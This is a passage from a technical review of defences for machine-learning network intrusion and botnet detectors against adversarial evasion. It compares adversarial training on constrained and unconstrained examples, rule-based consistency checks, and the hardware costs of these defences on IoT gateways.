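Training on impossible examples protected the detectors as well as training on constrained ones. It also reduced performance on unaltered traffic less, the opposite of what Vitorino and colleagues would predict. On Virut, training on PGD's impossible examples lowered ROC AUC by 1.2 points, while training on FENCE's constrained examples lowered it by 8.1. The comparison is uneven, though, because the team used a variant of PGD that is designed to preserve accuracy on unaltered data by stopping as soon as an example fools the model.

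Neris provides the best evidence, because the Rbot detector was only a little better than guessing and FENCE rarely fooled it even before hardening. The perfect scores don't rule out an increase in false alarms. ROC AUC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, so a detector could start labelling much more normal traffic as botnet traffic without any change in its score. The team reports no false-alarm rate for these detectors. The paper's text gives 99.70% as the accuracy reached in the botnet case, which differs slightly from its table but hardly affects the result.

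### Why the impossible examples worked

To explain the result, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes made by the two attacks, PGD and FENCE. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity averaged 0.88 on Neris, 0.97 on Rbot and 0.90 on Virut.

They also compared the size of the changes, using a measure they call aggressiveness:

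aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xₙₙ)

Here x is the original row, x̂ is the altered row, and xₙₙ is the nearest correctly classified row in the class the attacker wants, which is benign. A value of 1 means the attack moved the row by the distance between x and xₙₙ. PGD averaged 0.12, 0.06 and 0.13 on the three botnets, and FENCE averaged 0.49, 0.09 and 0.54. The team calls these values similar, although FENCE moved the Neris and Virut rows about four times as far as PGD did.

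Both attacks relied on the same feature, the total bytes sent from port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. PGD changed every feature it was allowed to change, but this one most. FENCE changed only a few features substantially, including this one. A network that learns from PGD examples not to rely on this total will also resist FENCE, even if the other values in those examples make no sense together.

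The experiment's design probably caused some of this overlap. PGD and FENCE both follow the gradient of the same kind of network, so they are likely to find the same weak point. An attacker who cannot see the gradient might find a different one. PGD also seems to have left unchanged the features an attacker can't control, so even the "unrealistic" examples satisfied one important constraint.

### Weaker results on text and malware

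Generic examples helped much less in the team's other two experiments. For text, they trained a language model on the output of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and tested it against attacks that replace words with synonyms. Before this training, the model correctly classified 12.22% of the film review sentences altered by PWWS, a synonym attack. Training on misspellings raised this to 19.57%, while training on synonyms from another attack, TextFooler, raised it to 27.51%. The pattern was the same on two other text datasets, and generating up to four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap.

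The malware detector was a random forest. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits Windows program files and runs them to check that they still work. The study also used MoEvA2, with and without its rules. MoEvA2 searches for altered feature values by repeated mutation and selection.

| Training examples | Share obeying the written rules | Accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.83% |
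| MoEvA2 without rules | 2% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

Training on examples from MoEvA2 with rules, which obeyed every written rule, helped no more than training on impossible ones. On the botnets, examples that broke the rules worked perfectly. Obeying the rules therefore seems to matter less than resembling the attack that the model later faces. In the malware experiment, the training examples did not resemble that attack. All three feature-space methods had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 with AIMED, and their average aggressiveness was at most 0.02, compared with 42.26 for AIMED.

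Similar direction and size can't be the whole explanation either. On the two text datasets where the team measured them, the misspellings and synonyms had cosine similarities of 0.89 and 0.92 and almost equal aggressiveness, yet the protection was only partial. The team found that the misspelled examples clustered together while the synonym examples spread more widely, which would leave much of the vulnerable region uncovered. (They measured text inside the language model and botnet traffic on its features, so the similarity figures are only roughly comparable.)

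The three experiments give little support to the warning about poisoning. After training on generic examples, the largest fall in accuracy on ordinary inputs was 3.9 points, on a dataset of offensive tweets, and the malware detector's accuracy did not fall at all. But the ordinary test data came from the same collections as the training data, so a hardened model could still do badly on a different network.

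### Would PGD training work for IoT detectors?

The botnet result may not carry over to the IoT. The CTU-13 detectors took totals for each port as input, whereas most columns in Vitorino and colleagues' version of IoT-23 were categorical. PGD pushes such columns towards fractional values, which no real attack can produce. That should make its examples less like realistic ones, although none of these studies measured the similarity on IoT flows.

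The type of model may also matter. The botnet detectors were neural networks, so PGD could attack them directly. Many IoT detectors are tree ensembles, and for these PGD has to attack a substitute network instead. The team did this for the malware detector, and PGD training added only 0.58 points of accuracy. The realistic attack in that experiment was also very different, so we can't tell how much the model type contributed.

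An experiment on IoT data would need to train the same detector on no adversarial examples, on generic examples and on valid examples, then attack each version with valid traffic from a method that none of them had seen. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Security Analysis of IoT Traffic Classification Systems Under Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, come close to this design. They used CICIoT2023 and compared constrained with unconstrained adversarial training, keeping each device's flows in only one of the training, validation and test sets. They report that constrained training works better, but they give the success rate of untargeted attacks against their defence as 18% in one place and 11.2% in another. Their test attacks also followed the same rules as their constrained training examples, which gave that method an advantage.

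Mukhef (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)*, trained a TabTransformer, a neural network for tables, on examples that satisfied traffic constraints. The model outperformed tuned tree ensembles under constrained attacks on Bot-IoT and UNSW-NB15. This is encouraging for training on valid examples, but the study compared different kinds of model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using valid examples.

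### Alatwi's hardened ensemble

Alatwi reports one of the most impressive defences trained on generic examples. She ran eight attacks against a neural network using 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which includes traffic from conventional and IoT networks. She used about 821,000 of the resulting examples for training and 205,000 for testing, and trained detectors to label each flow as normal, attack or adversarial.

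Her final detector combined many LightGBM models trained this way. According to her summary, it cut the average attack success rate from 0.41 to 0.03. The starting rate is 0.56 in the results section, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is large either way. Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded against the ensemble. The eighth, ZOO, succeeded 27% of the time, which accounts for the entire 0.03 average.

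The test attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, HopSkipJump, ZOO, JSMA and two versions of Carlini–Wagner. In an earlier chapter of the same thesis, Alatwi had judged all of these unrealistic except JSMA, which she had not tested there. She doesn't report how many of the new examples broke traffic rules.

The ensemble may therefore have learned to spot the marks that these methods leave. Alatwi also trained a second model to name the attack that produced each example, with 97% accuracy. It identified FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO almost perfectly. Some of the marks could be out-of-range or fractional values, which real traffic would not contain. The results for ZOO fit this suspicion, since its targeted version had broken the fewest rules in the earlier experiment. But one version of Carlini–Wagner had also broken relatively few, and the ensemble stopped all of its examples.

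The design favoured the defence in other ways. Alatwi used the same eight methods to produce the training and test examples, and she generated all the examples by attacking a separate neural network. She never attacked the finished ensemble directly, so the test doesn't show how well the ensemble would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. She acknowledges that new kinds of attack could get through.

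Adversarial training without the ensemble gave mixed results even against familiar attacks. Across her individual models, it reduced PGD's success rate to 5% and FGSM's to 3%, but ZOO's rose to 44% and that of the L∞ version of Carlini–Wagner rose to 39%. An ensemble of models without adversarial training held the L∞ attack to 9%, but PGD succeeded 98% of the time. The two defences together did far better than either alone, but only against attacks that the detector had trained on.

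### Rejecting rows that break traffic rules

If a detector is mainly good at spotting impossible rows, a list of rules could do the same job more simply. The rules would check each row for consistency before the model classifies it and raise an alert if, say, the row lists two protocols or its rate doesn't match its bytes and duration.

Dyrmishi and colleagues used such checks to judge how realistic their examples were, and the results show how the same checks would perform as a defence. For text, they used a proofreading tool.

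| Task | Generic examples caught | Realistic examples caught |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet detection | 100% of PGD | 0% of FENCE |
| Windows malware detection | 100% of PGD | 0% of AIMED |
| Text classification | 87.4% of DeepWordBug | 7.31% of TextFooler |

A check for inconsistent rows could eliminate most of the evasion in a laboratory test without stopping a real attacker. This is because the exporter in a working detector computes every row from packets that arrived, so even an altered attack produces a consistent row.

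A check based on Zaro's eight arithmetic identities has the same limit. It would have caught most of his altered flows without false alarms on his test data, but none of the flows he repaired during the attack. At the largest budget, the repaired flows fooled the convolutional network almost as often as the unrepaired ones.

A check is more useful where the attacker can set the numbers directly, as on a hijacked sensor node that reports its own energy use. Meskini and colleagues assume an attacker who has compromised IoT devices and can reach their sensor readings. Comparing a node's reported energy use with the number of messages it sent could expose a forgery, unless the attacker kept the two figures consistent.

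Li and Zhang apply fixed rules and also reject flows that lie far from the usual traffic patterns. This could stop some attacks that are possible but unusual. It also has the familiar weakness of anomaly detection, because a software update can make a device's harmless traffic look unusual too.

### What defences cost on small hardware

Adversarial training takes place before deployment, usually on a more powerful machine than the gateway. It changes the values of a neural network's weights but not their number, so the detector needs no extra time or memory afterwards. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an estimate that continually generating new examples makes the training take eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

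For network flows, however, computing time is a weak reason to choose impossible examples. FENCE took eight times as long as PGD per example, a much smaller gap than for malware. Vitorino and colleagues needed "a few additional seconds" to make A2PM's simple variations for their IoT training sets. A2PM can still break arithmetic links between features, as the Slowloris example showed, but recalculating a rate from bytes and duration takes very little computing.

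Defences that run alongside the detector add continuing overhead. Meskini and colleagues tested several on their sensor and vehicle-charging data. The best, a small gradient-boosting model trained to detect altered inputs, had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.99. It was trained on mild changes from two attacks but also detected stronger changes and attacks missing from its training data. Models trained without adversarial examples scored 0.28 to 0.42.

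Some defences borrowed from image recognition were poorly suited to this data. One rounds every input to a few levels, like reducing the number of colours in a picture. This can erase differences that matter in tabular data, even when the same rounding would hardly alter a picture. With 16 levels per feature, the anomaly detectors' F1 scores on the charging data fell to about 0.27 under attack, compared with averages of 0.70 to 0.92 without rounding.

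The published costs of these defences need careful reading.

| Defence | Hardware | Time | Memory | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meskini and colleagues' small added models | Not stated | Under 0.1 ms | Not given | Under 0.00004 kWh |
| Li and Zhang's classifier | Workstation processor | 21.4 ms | 58 MB | Not given |
| Alatwi's ensemble | Laptop-class processor | Not given | Not given | Not given |

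The time and energy limits that Meskini and colleagues report can't both describe a single decision. The energy limit, 0.00004 kWh, is 144 joules, and using that much within the time limit of 0.1 ms would take 1.4 megawatts. The energy figure probably covers many decisions, but they don't say how many. For comparison, the Siemens gateway discussed earlier used 0.0035 joules to classify one flow.

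Li and Zhang describe their classifier as suitable for gateways with 128 MB to 2 GB of memory and one to four processor cores. On the smallest of these, a 58 MB model would take up almost half the memory. They also report 650 flows per second at 21.4 ms per flow, which means processing about 14 flows at once. A workstation processor may manage that easily, but a gateway with one slow core probably would not.

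*EcoDefender* (2025) reports that many autoencoder designs are also resource-intensive to run continuously on edge devices, because reconstructing each input takes extra computation and memory traffic. Alatwi calls her framework lightweight, but it combines many models and adds a second classifier for the flows it labels adversarial. Without measurements on a gateway, it is unclear whether the device could run the framework alongside its normal work.
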